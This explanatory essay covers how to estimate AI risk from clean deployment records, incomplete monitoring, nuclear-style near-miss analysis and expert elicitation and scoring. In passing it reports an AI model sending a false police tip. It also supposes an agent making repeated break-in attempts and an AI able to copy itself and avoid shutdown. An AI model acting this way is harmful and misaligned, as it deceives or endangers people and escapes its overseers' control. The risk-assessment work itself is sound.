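A uniform prior, which treats every risk from 0% to 100% as equally likely, is equivalent to having seen one imaginary incident in two deployments. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice for people who claim no prior knowledge, is equivalent to half an imaginary incident in one deployment. The table compares these two priors with the opinions of three experts.

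| Prior | Imaginary record | Estimate before | Estimate after 300 clean deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 in 2 | 50% | 0.33% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 in 1 | 50% | 0.17% |
| Worried expert, open to persuasion | 1 in 10 | 10% | 0.32% |
| Worried expert, firmly convinced | 10 in 100 | 10% | 2.5% |
| Relaxed expert | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0097% |

The two "ignorant" priors give estimates that differ by a factor of two from the same data. The estimates of the firmly convinced expert and the relaxed one still differ by a factor of more than 250. The relaxed expert has learned almost nothing from the 300 deployments, since he expected no serious incidents anyway.

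*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies similar arithmetic to tests in which people try to make an AI model produce harmful output. About 458 clean trials, meaning trials without harmful output, multiply the odds that the model's rate of harmful output is 0.5% rather than 1% by ten. The same change in the odds that the rate is 0.0005% rather than 0.001% takes about 460,000 clean trials. Evaluators can therefore learn a good deal about common harms from clean results, but very little about rare ones.

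A test that better distinguishes dangerous systems from acceptable ones needs far fewer trials. Kaur describes a testing campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous systems but only 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the system is acceptable rise ninefold. A campaign that succeeds equally often against both kinds of system gives no information when it fails, however high its success rate.

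### What failure-free operation can prove

Software engineers faced this problem before AI developers did. Aviation rules called for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how much failure-free testing would show that a system was that reliable.

They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no prior knowledge of it. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer's probability that the system will run for another t hours without one is:

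t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The system therefore has an even chance of running without failing for as long as it already has. After 1,000 hours, its chance of surviving another million is about 0.1%. It has an even chance of surviving another billion hours only after someone has watched it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

An observer who starts with a favourable opinion of a system needs less testing, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that opinion. Littlewood and Strigini considered an engineer who wants to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, the engineer has to give it a 46% chance before the test, and the test raises that to 50%.

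A developer's good record with earlier products is only weak evidence that its next one will be safe. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer starts with no knowledge of its success rate, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For an AI company whose last ten models all proved safe, the chance that the next one is safe would be 11/12, leaving about an 8% chance that it isn't. Even this estimate assumes that the new model resembles the old ones.

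AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can run many copies of a model at once and collect hundreds of thousands of trials in a short time. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier work. Faster computers had by then made large numbers of simulated tests possible for other software, and they thought this made other doubts more important, such as whether the testing equipment would recognise a failure. The lowest failure probability that can be demonstrated depends on the system and the evidence, and they rejected a common reading of their earlier paper, that nobody can ever demonstrate one below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

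A safety case can sometimes rest on a weaker claim, which takes less evidence to support. When British regulators assessed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, its shutdown software had to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system could also shut the reactor down. Later testing supported that figure with high confidence. The equivalent for AI would be to add safeguards that do not depend on the model behaving well, and then claim less for the model itself.

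### Stating only part of a prior

The Sizewell case appears in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), which introduced a method now called conservative Bayesian inference. Experts find it hard to give a probability for every possible level of risk, so with this method they give only one, such as "I am 90% confident that the risk is at most 0.1%". The analyst then updates every prior that fits the expert's statement and keeps the worst result (*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, 2025).

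Suppose an assessor says only that she is 90% confident that the chance of a serious incident in each deployment is at most 0.1%. Before any deployments, the most pessimistic prior consistent with this puts 90% probability on a risk of exactly 0.1% and 10% on a risk of 100%. Her worst-case estimate is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 10.1%, nearly all of which comes from her 10% doubt.

One clean deployment rules out a 100% risk of disaster, so the worst case changes. The analyst now looks for the level of risk at which the doubtful 10% would raise the estimate most. If the 10% is placed at a very high risk, the clean record nearly eliminates it, and if it is placed close to 0.1%, it hardly changes the estimate. After 300 clean deployments, the worst case is to place it at a risk of about 0.44%.

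| | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of 0.44% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of 300 clean deployments | 74% | 26% |
| Probability after | 96.2% | 3.8% |

The worst-case estimate is then 0.962 × 0.1% + 0.038 × 0.44%, or about 0.113%. Repeating the calculation for other numbers of deployments gives:

| Clean deployments | Worst-case estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.47% |
| 100 | 0.14% |
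| 300 | 0.113% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |

When the doubt is small, a good approximation is y + (0.37/n) × x/(1 − x), where y is the claimed limit, x is the doubt and n is the number of clean deployments.

The estimate never falls below 0.1%, however long the clean record, because the worst-case prior puts all the assessor's confidence at the limit of her claim. Bishop and colleagues show that the estimate can fall further if she also gives some probability to the system having no faults. That may be reasonable for a simple shutdown device if engineers have formally checked its design, but it would be hard to defend for a large language model.

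The method assumes the worst about anything the expert leaves unspecified, but it does not correct her stated 90% if that is overconfident. Among the security officials Friedman surveyed, statements given a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time. If the expert's claim also deserves only 57%, the worst case before the first deployment rises from 10% to 43%. After 300 clean deployments, the change is modest, from 0.113% to 0.17%. Her calibration therefore matters most when a system is new and the company has to decide whether to release it.

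*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) makes a similar point about safety claims for new aircraft. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the chance of disaster per flight is at most one in a billion, and sure that it is at most one in 1,000 even if that claim is wrong. The worst-case estimate for the next flight is then about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed figure. Proving a lower figure with the same 99% confidence would make no practical difference to this estimate. An AI company in this position would gain more from looking for mistakes in its safety argument than from trying to support a lower figure.

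### Why AI systems break the assumptions

All these calculations assume that future deployments resemble past ones, but AI companies replace or modify their models every few months. Even a fix can invalidate the earlier record. Littlewood and Strigini warn that it may introduce a new fault of unknown size, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the software for a long time again.

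An assessor can apply evidence from an old model to a new one if she can argue that the new one is at least as safe. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) studies such arguments, which engineers often call "proven in use". The assessor must also estimate the probability that the argument is correct. Suppose she is 80% confident that the new model is no riskier than the old one, and sure that its risk is at most 5% in any case. Her worst-case estimate for the new model is 0.8 × 0.113% + 0.2 × 5%, or about 1.1%. This is nearly ten times the old model's 0.113% because of her 20% doubt about the comparison.

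Deployments of the same model are not independent either. If the 300 deployments used only three models, and any serious weakness would have shown up in every deployment of the model that had it, the developer has in effect observed only three trials. The exact version of the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 63% on the chance that the next model has such a weakness. The effective number of trials will usually be somewhere between three and 300, but it can't be worked out from the number of deployments alone.

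The way people use a system also changes. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to predict reliability in one setting from tests in another. An AI model that has caused no harm while office workers used it may still be dangerous once criminals learn how to use it, or once its developer connects it to email and bank accounts.

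Failure-free tests are also harder to interpret for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) argues that such tests can put an upper limit on the risk of a whole campaign of actions only when combined with a model of the consequences an agent faces after failed attempts. This matters because an agent with a 0.1% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts, if failed attempts have no consequences for it.

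### When nobody would have noticed an incident

Bishop and colleagues assume that the people watching a system recognise every failure. This assumption can be badly wrong for AI, since some of the incidents that developers discovered in 2026 had gone unnoticed for months. If developers detect only some incidents, a record of no incidents in 300 deployments means only that none were detected.

If they detect 30% of serious incidents, the 300 deployments provide about as much evidence as 90 perfectly monitored ones. The table reworks the example, still with an assessor who was 90% confident that the risk was at most 0.1%.

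| Detection of incidents | 95% upper bound | Assessor's worst-case estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 0.113% |
| 30% | 3.3% | 0.14% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.23% |
| Probably 30%, but a one-in-five chance of none | No useful bound | 2.4% |

A low detection rate does limited damage to the assessor's estimate if she knows the rate. The damage is much greater in the last row, where she thinks there is an 80% chance that the monitoring catches 30% of incidents and a 20% chance that it catches none, for example because nobody is reading the relevant logs. A clean record then has at least a 20% chance of occurring at any level of risk, so it no longer gives her a 95% upper bound.

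The worst-case estimate in the last row eventually rises further as more deployments pass without a detected incident, reaching 8.6% after 10,000. If the monitoring worked, even a system with a risk of 0.1% would probably have produced a detected incident by then, so the lack of one begins to suggest that the monitoring doesn't work. This worst case is extreme because it allows for a system that causes an undetected incident in every deployment. If the assessor can rule out any risk above 5%, her estimate after 300 deployments is only 0.22%, though it also rises with further deployments in which no incident is detected.

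The easiest way for a developer to check whether its monitoring detects incidents is to plant simulated ones in its own logs and count how many its staff find. Finding 30 of 100 would show that staff can detect some incidents, at least those like the planted ones.

Detecting failures is also of limited use if the records omit the type of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider software that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene to avoid danger. The software can brake unnecessarily or fail to brake when it should, and a log that records both only as "failures" doesn't distinguish them. Salako and Muhammad found that using such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the analyst makes pessimistic assumptions about the missing detail.

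### Learning from near misses

An assessor with no accidents to study can look at events that came close to becoming accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this since 1979 through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which it set up shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. The review group under Harold Lewis that had criticised the Reactor Safety Study recommended the idea in 1978.

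The programme works in five steps:

1. Plant operators send the NRC reports of unusual events, and NRC staff read these along with the results of inspections.
2. Staff screen out minor events. The NRC's criteria exclude, for example, the failure of a component that leaves its backups intact, and events with no appreciable effect on safety systems.
3. Analysts take a risk model of the plant, which sets out the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core, and mark the failures that actually happened, as NRC (1999) describes.
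4. They calculate the probability that the remaining failures would also have occurred. This is the conditional probability of core damage. If the event was a hidden defect, such as a pump that would not have started, they calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.
5. An event with a result of at least one in a million counts as a precursor, and one with at least one in 1,000 counts as a significant precursor. The NRC publishes the results and looks for trends.

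Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power while one of its two emergency generators is under repair. The analyst gives the outage and the repair a probability of 1 because they happened. If the other generator has a 1 in 20 chance of failing to start, and engineers have a 1 in 10 chance of failing to restore power in time, the conditional probability of core damage is 1/20 × 1/10, or 1 in 200. These figures are invented, but a real event with that result would be a significant precursor.

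Few reports get that far. Of the 165 that plants filed in 2024, staff screened out 141 and analysed 24, according to Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*. For 2020, Thaggard (2021), in *Transmittal of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2020 Annual Report*, reported seven precursors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* gives totals for 1969 to 2005:

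| Conditional probability of core damage | Events above this level |
|---|---|
| (All events evaluated) | 63,005 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 262 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 237 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 166 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 3 |

The 262 precursors give us much more data than the single meltdown at Three Mile Island. Adding up their probabilities gives an expected 0.36 to 3.6 core-damage accidents, which is consistent with the one that happened. But this is a weak test, because three events account for about 84% of the total and Three Mile Island is probably one of them.

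The method is also more informative about the industry than about any one plant. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) notes that the programme's main aim has always been to measure the risk from all operating plants together.

### What an AI version would need

The first two steps would be fairly easy to copy if developers had to report unusual events and a regulator set rules for screening them. The third and fourth are much harder because they require a model of how an event could turn into serious harm and a failure rate for each remaining safeguard. Nuclear engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail.

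A spam filter caught the false police tip from one of Anthropic's models. To calculate how close the tip came to causing harm, an analyst would need to know how often the filter lets such messages through, how often detectives act on an anonymous tip, and how often acting on a false one hurts somebody. She could measure the first rate by sending test messages, and police records might help with the second, but she would largely have to guess the third.

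Common standards would matter too, because two companies using their own risk models might rate similar events at one in 100 and one in 100,000. The NRC applies its own models to every plant, and its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page has a public database of all the precursors it has found.

Near misses can make people less worried, which is a serious objection to relying on them. Before the *Challenger* accident, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets on several flights without causing a disaster. Feynman complained that NASA had treated these flights as evidence of safety. Because the gas had eaten only a third of the way through a seal, officials spoke of a safety factor of three, although the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all.

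The officials were partly right, since a safeguard that holds does deserve more trust, but they overlooked what the event revealed about everything that failed before it. Suppose an assessor believes that a system's outer safeguards fail in one deployment in 1,000. She thinks its last safeguard is equally likely to be strong, failing 1% of the time, or weak, failing 50% of the time. The average of those two rates is 25.5%, so she estimates the risk at 0.1% × 25.5%, or about 0.026% per deployment.

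In the next 300 deployments, the outer safeguards fail three times and the last one holds each time. She should now be 89% confident that the last safeguard is strong, which cuts its expected failure rate from 25.5% to 6.6%. But the outer safeguards have failed in 1% of deployments, ten times as often as she expected. If she adopts that rate, her estimate of the chance that all the safeguards fail in a deployment rises to about 0.066%, or 2.6 times what it was. Someone who considered only the last safeguard's record would have lowered that estimate.

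The estimate could properly have fallen if she had expected the outer safeguards to fail three times in 300 deployments, because she would have learned only that the last safeguard was better than she feared. Near misses are useful evidence when someone has written down in advance how often they expect each safeguard to fail.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Precursor analysis depends on probabilistic risk assessment, the step-by-step method behind the Reactor Safety Study. Several groups are trying to adapt that method to AI.

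*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. The assessor looks for hazards in a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, and traces how each hazard could lead to harm in society. The assessor then places its likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and records the evidence and assumptions behind them. The workbook combines the results into a report card. Wisakanto and colleagues chose bands because historical data on these harms are scarce or missing, so a precise probability would be misleading.

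The traditional method of estimating a system's risk from the failure rates of its parts does not transfer directly to AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network in this way. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never considered, and its chance of failure can change over time.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found that most published estimates of AI risk stop at measuring what models can do. They argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not a measure of risk, because it leaves out who might misuse the model, whom they might attack and how the harm would come about. For a case in which someone uses an AI model to make a biological weapon, the inputs divide roughly like this:

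| Input | Available data | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Test scores | Whether the tests cover the dangerous tasks |
| How well its safeguards hold | Results of attempts to defeat them | Attacks that nobody has tried |
| How many people would try | A few past cases | Nearly everything |
| How much the model helps them | A few trials with volunteers | Whether attackers resemble the volunteers |
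| How much harm would follow | Past outbreaks | How a new kind of outbreak would spread |

Most of the data are in the first two rows, where AI developers can run tests. Better tests will therefore make part of the calculation more precise but leave much of the uncertainty in the final figure. To fill the gaps, Touzet and colleagues recommend structured elicitation from experts, with attention to their calibration. They also want researchers to check how well laboratory results predict real-world harm.

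Combining the steps also compounds the uncertainty. Suppose experts can place each of the five inputs only within a factor of ten. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a 90% range for the product spans a factor of about 130. If the experts are too optimistic or too pessimistic about every step, the errors don't cancel, and the possible results span a factor of 100,000. The events may also be linked, since a group skilled enough to defeat a model's safeguards is probably better than average at the laboratory work too. Touzet and colleagues note that published estimates tend to omit such links.

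Breaking a risk into steps still has an advantage over asking for a single number, because a developer can score an assessor's forecasts for some of the steps, such as whether testers will get past a safeguard, and correct those forecasts without waiting for an epidemic.

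## How can experts be tested when the outcomes that matter are unavailable?

An expert's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 may go unscored for decades, but organisers can still test the expert with seed questions, whose answers they already know or will soon learn. Seed questions are the basis of the classical model, the method Roger Cooke's expert panels use.

### Weighting experts by their answers to seed questions

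The classical model has six steps:

1. The organisers write seed questions that resemble the target question, the one they care about. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the target was future price changes, so the seed questions concerned past ones.
2. For each quantity, every expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% value. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below the first, an even chance that it is below the second, and a 5% chance that it is above the third.
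3. These values create four intervals. The organisers count how many true answers fell into each and convert the counts into a calibration score.
4. They also give each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
5. They multiply the two scores, give no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off, and scale the other products so that they add up to 100%.
6. They use these weights to average the experts' distributions for the target question.

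The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For N seed questions, the organisers calculate:

2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

Here s is the share of true answers that fall in each interval, and p is the share that should fall there (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%). The score is the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds the result.

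The information score compares the expert's distribution with one that spreads probability evenly over the plausible range. It is Σ p ln(p/r), averaged over the questions, where p is the expert's probability for each interval and r is the share of the range that the interval covers.

Suppose two experts estimate a new AI model's success rate on each of ten hacking tests, which the organisers have run without publishing the results. For every test, expert A answers 20%, 40% and 60%, while expert B answers 30%, 40% and 50%.

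| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers below the 5% value | 1 | 2 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 4 | 3 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4 | 3 |
| Above the 95% value | 1 | 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 0.56 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 80% | 20% |

Expert B's ranges are half as wide as Expert A's, which doubles her information score. But four true answers fell outside her ranges, compared with two for A, and this cut her calibration score to about an eighth of A's. If a fifth had fallen outside, her calibration score would have been about 0.014, and a cut-off of 0.05 would have given her no weight. Analysts often choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

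Suppose the target question is how much damage AI-assisted attacks will cause next year. If A's distribution gives a 10% chance of more than $1 billion and B's gives 1%, the weighted average is 8.2%. Equal weights would give 5.5%.

### Does skill on seed questions carry over?

In 26 of 33 studies since 2006, Cooke's weights gave a better combined score than either of two simpler averages. This is weak evidence, because the studies used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test the result. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises this objection to an earlier comparison of 45 studies.

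Cross-validation is a fairer test. Analysts set the weights using some of the seed questions and score the combined forecast on the rest. In 2014, Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every way of splitting the questions and found that performance weights still beat equal weights. The weighted forecasts were less well calibrated on the held-out questions than on those used to set the weights. Later researchers recommended using 80% of the questions to set the weights, which would leave only two out of ten for testing.

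Cross-validation shows that skill carries over from some seed questions to others, but cannot show that it carries over to the target. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* raises the same doubt about quantities that the seed questions do not cover. In one of Cooke's early experiments, experienced teachers at a technical training institution did much better than their students on technical questions, but the two groups did about equally well on questions outside the field. Cooke concluded that seed questions must come from the experts' own field. The experiment also shows that good judgement on one kind of question may reveal little about judgement on another.

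This matters more for AI risk than for food prices. Expert A may be good at predicting the results of hacking tests without knowing how many criminals would use the model or how quickly their victims would recover. The people who best predicted the results of the laboratory trial with novices were slightly less worried about an outbreak than the rest, but it is unclear whether skill at predicting one trial makes their estimates of that risk more accurate.

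Developers' confidential records may supply good seed questions even when few incidents are public, because outside assessors cannot look up the answers. For example, a developer could ask assessors how many of last month's 1,000 flagged conversations involved real misuse, and disclose the answer only to the organisers.

Having too few seed questions is also a problem. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's argument that ten are not enough to establish whether an expert is calibrated. They calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two calibrations would take 1,546 judgements. Weighting experts equally at least avoids giving some much more influence than others on so little evidence.

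The calibration score also assumes that the seed questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) shows that a single shared surprise can give a perfectly calibrated expert a very low score. If an unexpectedly strong AI model pushed the true answers to all ten questions into the interval above her 50% value, she would score about 0.001. The paper's correction effectively treats dependent questions as a smaller number of independent ones. If the ten counted as three, her score would be about 0.19.

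Critics have also objected that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, so an expert might sometimes score better by reporting something other than what she believes. Defenders of the model reply that its combined score is proper in the long run, as the number of seed questions grows, but this is less reassuring when there are only ten.

### The IDEA protocol

Some organisers try to improve everyone's estimates instead of picking out the best experts. One way to do this is the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method. The RAND Corporation developed Delphi in the 1950s, and it collects anonymous answers over several rounds. In IDEA, experts first investigate the question and make individual estimates. They then discuss the group's answers and estimate again, and the organisers aggregate the second estimates.

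For each quantity, the experts answer four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest?

Because experts choose different levels of confidence, analysts usually convert the ranges to a common level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 40, her range is 30 to 60, and she is 60% confident in it. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distances from her best guess by 90/60, which gives 25 to 70. This calculation doesn't correct for overconfidence, so if she is overconfident, the 90% range will probably be too narrow as well.

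The fourth question is meant to reduce overconfidence. Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the format in 2010 with epidemiologists, ecologists and other specialists. Ranges that should have contained the true value 80% of the time contained it about 68% of the time. The experts were still overconfident, but less so than in most earlier research.

### What calibration training can do

Training improves calibration on questions whose answers are quickly available. In experiments published in 1980, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people repeated sets of questions, each followed by detailed feedback. The participants' calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

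Less intensive training can also help. In forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies, training that took less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. Friedman's two-minute exercise for security officials had a similar effect, but such lessons suit only overconfident people.

None of these studies tested whether training improves estimates of rare catastrophes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose that forecasters practise estimating probabilities in simulated worlds, including probabilities below 1%. A computer can run a simulation a million times, so outcomes would no longer be scarce. Such practice might teach forecasters to distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk, but they would not learn from it which of those risks an AI system poses.

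### Scoring experts against one another

When the answers are unknown, organisers can compare experts' answers with other people's. In 2021, Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed a method called reciprocal scoring. The organisers randomly assign forecasters with good records to two teams, and each forecaster predicts the other team's median answer. The score can be the squared difference between the prediction and that median. Even when a question is about 2100, forecasters can learn within days how well they predicted the other team's median.

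The method is meant to reward forecasters for reporting their best estimate of the truth. Because forecasters are assigned to teams at random, neither team has reason to expect the other to be better informed. If a forecaster expects the other team to study the question carefully and answer honestly, her own best estimate is a sensible prediction of that team's median answer. Honest answers are then an equilibrium, meaning that no one can expect a better score by changing only her own answer.

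However, there are other equilibria, such as one where everyone says 50% because they expect everyone else to, and all score perfectly without thinking about the question. Karger and colleagues therefore want rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive. They describe the method as a "silver-standard" measure that organisers should trust only where it has proved statistically useful, for instance by predicting known outcomes. They report that reciprocal and ordinary accuracy scores are highly correlated on short-run questions with known answers.

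Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Each person answers a question and estimates what share of the group will give each answer. The score has two parts:

ln(actual share who gave your answer / average predicted share) + Σ x ln(y/x)

The average is geometric, x is the actual share for each possible answer, and y is the share you predicted. The second part is zero if your prediction is perfect and negative otherwise.

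Suppose 100 assessors say whether a system's annual risk of a serious incident is above 1%. Forty say yes and predict that 35% of the group will say yes. The other 60 say no and predict that 20% will say yes.

| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | First part of the score | Second part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 25.0% | +0.47 | −0.01 |
| No | 60% | 73.6% | −0.20 | −0.10 |

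The people who said yes score better, even though they are in the minority, because their answer was more common than the group expected.

The incentive depends on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is above 1% will then give a higher estimate of how many people share that belief than someone who disagrees with her. She therefore expects her true answer to be more common than the group predicts, and does best by giving it if everyone else is honest too. Prelec's proof requires a large group whose members start from the same prior beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. This is a doubtful description of experts on AI risk, since Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found that disagreement between their concerned and sceptical groups often stemmed from fundamental differences in worldview.

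Surrogate scoring replaces the unknown outcome with an imperfect substitute and then corrects for the substitute's errors. Let a be the chance that the substitute indicates an event when there was none, and b the chance that it misses a real one. If S(yes) is the forecaster's Brier score when the event happens and S(no) is her score when it does not, the rule is:

- If the substitute indicates an event: [(1 − a) × S(yes) − b × S(no)] / (1 − a − b)
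- If it does not: [(1 − b) × S(no) − a × S(yes)] / (1 − a − b)

On average, the errors cancel, and the forecaster gets the Brier score she would have got if the organisers had known the truth, so she has the same incentive to be honest, as *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) explains. This holds only if the substitute is right more often than it misleads (a + b is below 1) and its errors do not depend on her forecast.

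The public record of AI incidents could serve as the substitute. In the earlier example of 200 deployments, developers had ten incidents and disclosed three. The public record contained no false reports, so a = 0, and it missed 70% of incidents, so b = 0.7.

| Forecast | Score against the true outcomes | Score against the public record | Surrogate score, assuming 30% disclosure | Surrogate score, assuming 60% disclosure |
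|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0160 | 0.0475 | 0.0250 |
| 1.5% | 0.0487 | 0.0148 | 0.0487 | 0.0245 |

With the correct disclosure rate, surrogate scoring restores the true scores, and the 5% forecast scores better than the 1.5% forecast. If the organisers wrongly assume that developers disclose 60% of incidents, the 1.5% forecast scores better. This can also happen by chance when the organisers know the correct rate, because there is about a 15% chance that at most one of the ten incidents becomes public.

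The substitute's error rates are hard to find. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that used surrogate scoring for forecasts about scientific claims, and calls a substitute with known error rates "the remaining challenge". Without the true answers, the project could not claim much about whether it had identified the best experts. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* extends the method to cases where the organisers have only other people's forecasts and must build the substitute from them. In data from a forecasting competition, the resulting scores ranked forecasts much as ordinary scores did. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) notes that these experiments did not examine how well the method measures quality when people also try to manipulate their scores.

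### Why a group with a shared error can score well

Suppose the true risk of an incident is 5%, but both teams in a reciprocal scoring exercise rely on the same incomplete public record and their median answer is 1%. A forecaster who predicts 1.2% gets a nearly perfect score of 0.000004. One who knows about the confidential incidents and reports 5% scores 0.0016, which is 400 times worse. If she realises that the others lack her information, she will score best by reporting 1% and withholding what she knows.

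The truth serum can encourage people to report their beliefs honestly, but it doesn't solve this problem because those beliefs may be false. Surrogate scoring fails in a similar way when the substitute comes from other forecasters' answers. If they all make the same mistake, their agreement makes the substitute look reliable, so the organisers underestimate its error rates.

These methods are therefore better at detecting careless or dishonest answers than at detecting errors that a whole field shares. This affects how much weight to give one argument for lower estimates of AI risk, which is that less worried participants in the 2022 tournament were better at predicting other participants' answers. Their success suggests that they understood the range of opinion well. But AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated how quickly AI would improve, and predicting each other's forecasts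 perfectly would not have revealed this error.

### Linking a near event to a distant risk

Forecasters can also say how their estimate of a distant risk would change if something happened sooner. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that by 2030 evaluators will find an AI system able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. She puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 20% if they do and 5% if they don't. Her overall estimate should then be:

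0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%

If she had separately said 3%, her answers would be inconsistent, and the organisers could point this out without waiting for any outcome.

Conditional questions show what would change an expert's mind about AI risk, but not whether that change would be justified. Suppose an assessor gives an event a 30% chance of happening by 2030, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it happens and 5% if it does not. In 2030, evaluators can score her 30% forecast, but not the 20% or the 5%. A second assessor might also give the event a 30% chance but put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% if it happens and 0.05% if it does not. Both would get the same score in 2030, although the first believes the risk of catastrophe is 100 times as high as the second does.

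Rosenberg and colleagues looked for near-term questions whose answers would narrow the gap between concerned and sceptical participants' estimates of the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. Over eight weeks in 2023, the median sceptic worked for about 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. One of the most informative questions they found would close only about 5% of the gap on average when it resolves in 2030, or about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the typical pair of participants.

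One promising question was whether METR or a similar group would find dangerous capabilities such as autonomous replication. Sceptics wanted a real demonstration before taking theoretical arguments seriously, while the concerned group would be reassured if years passed without one. But most of the best questions for one group were not the best for the other. The concerned group cared more about progress in making AI systems follow human intentions, and the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much accuracy about 2030 should increase trust in a forecast for 2100.

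Another way to choose near-term questions is to look for a set of early warning signs. Karger and colleagues recommend signs that correlate strongly with the distant outcome but weakly with each other, so that each adds new information. But nobody can measure a sign's correlation with an event that has never happened, so the organisers have to choose the questions using expert judgement, which is what the questions are meant to test.

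### SaferAI's risk models

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, uses the IDEA protocol to estimate risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break an attack into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance of success at each step and the resulting damage. They first estimate these figures for attacks made without AI. Experts then estimate how each figure would change with help from an AI model that can solve test problems up to a given difficulty.

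For example, experts might consider an AI model that solves a particular coding problem more than nine times out of ten but usually fails at harder ones. They estimate the chance that a criminal group with access to this model could develop a certain type of malware. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty, and the analysts combine the answers in a simulation that gives every expert equal weight. One risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

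The experts did "simple calibration exercises", and superforecasters questioned their reasoning, but Murray and colleagues do not report the results of the exercises. Their main check on a human participant involved a cybersecurity expert who was reviewing twelve estimates. They secretly replaced three of the estimates, and the reasons given for them, with false ones, and he objected to all three. This shows that he was reading carefully and could recognise a wrong estimate, at least of the kind they planted. It does not show how accurate the other nine were, and it tested only one person.

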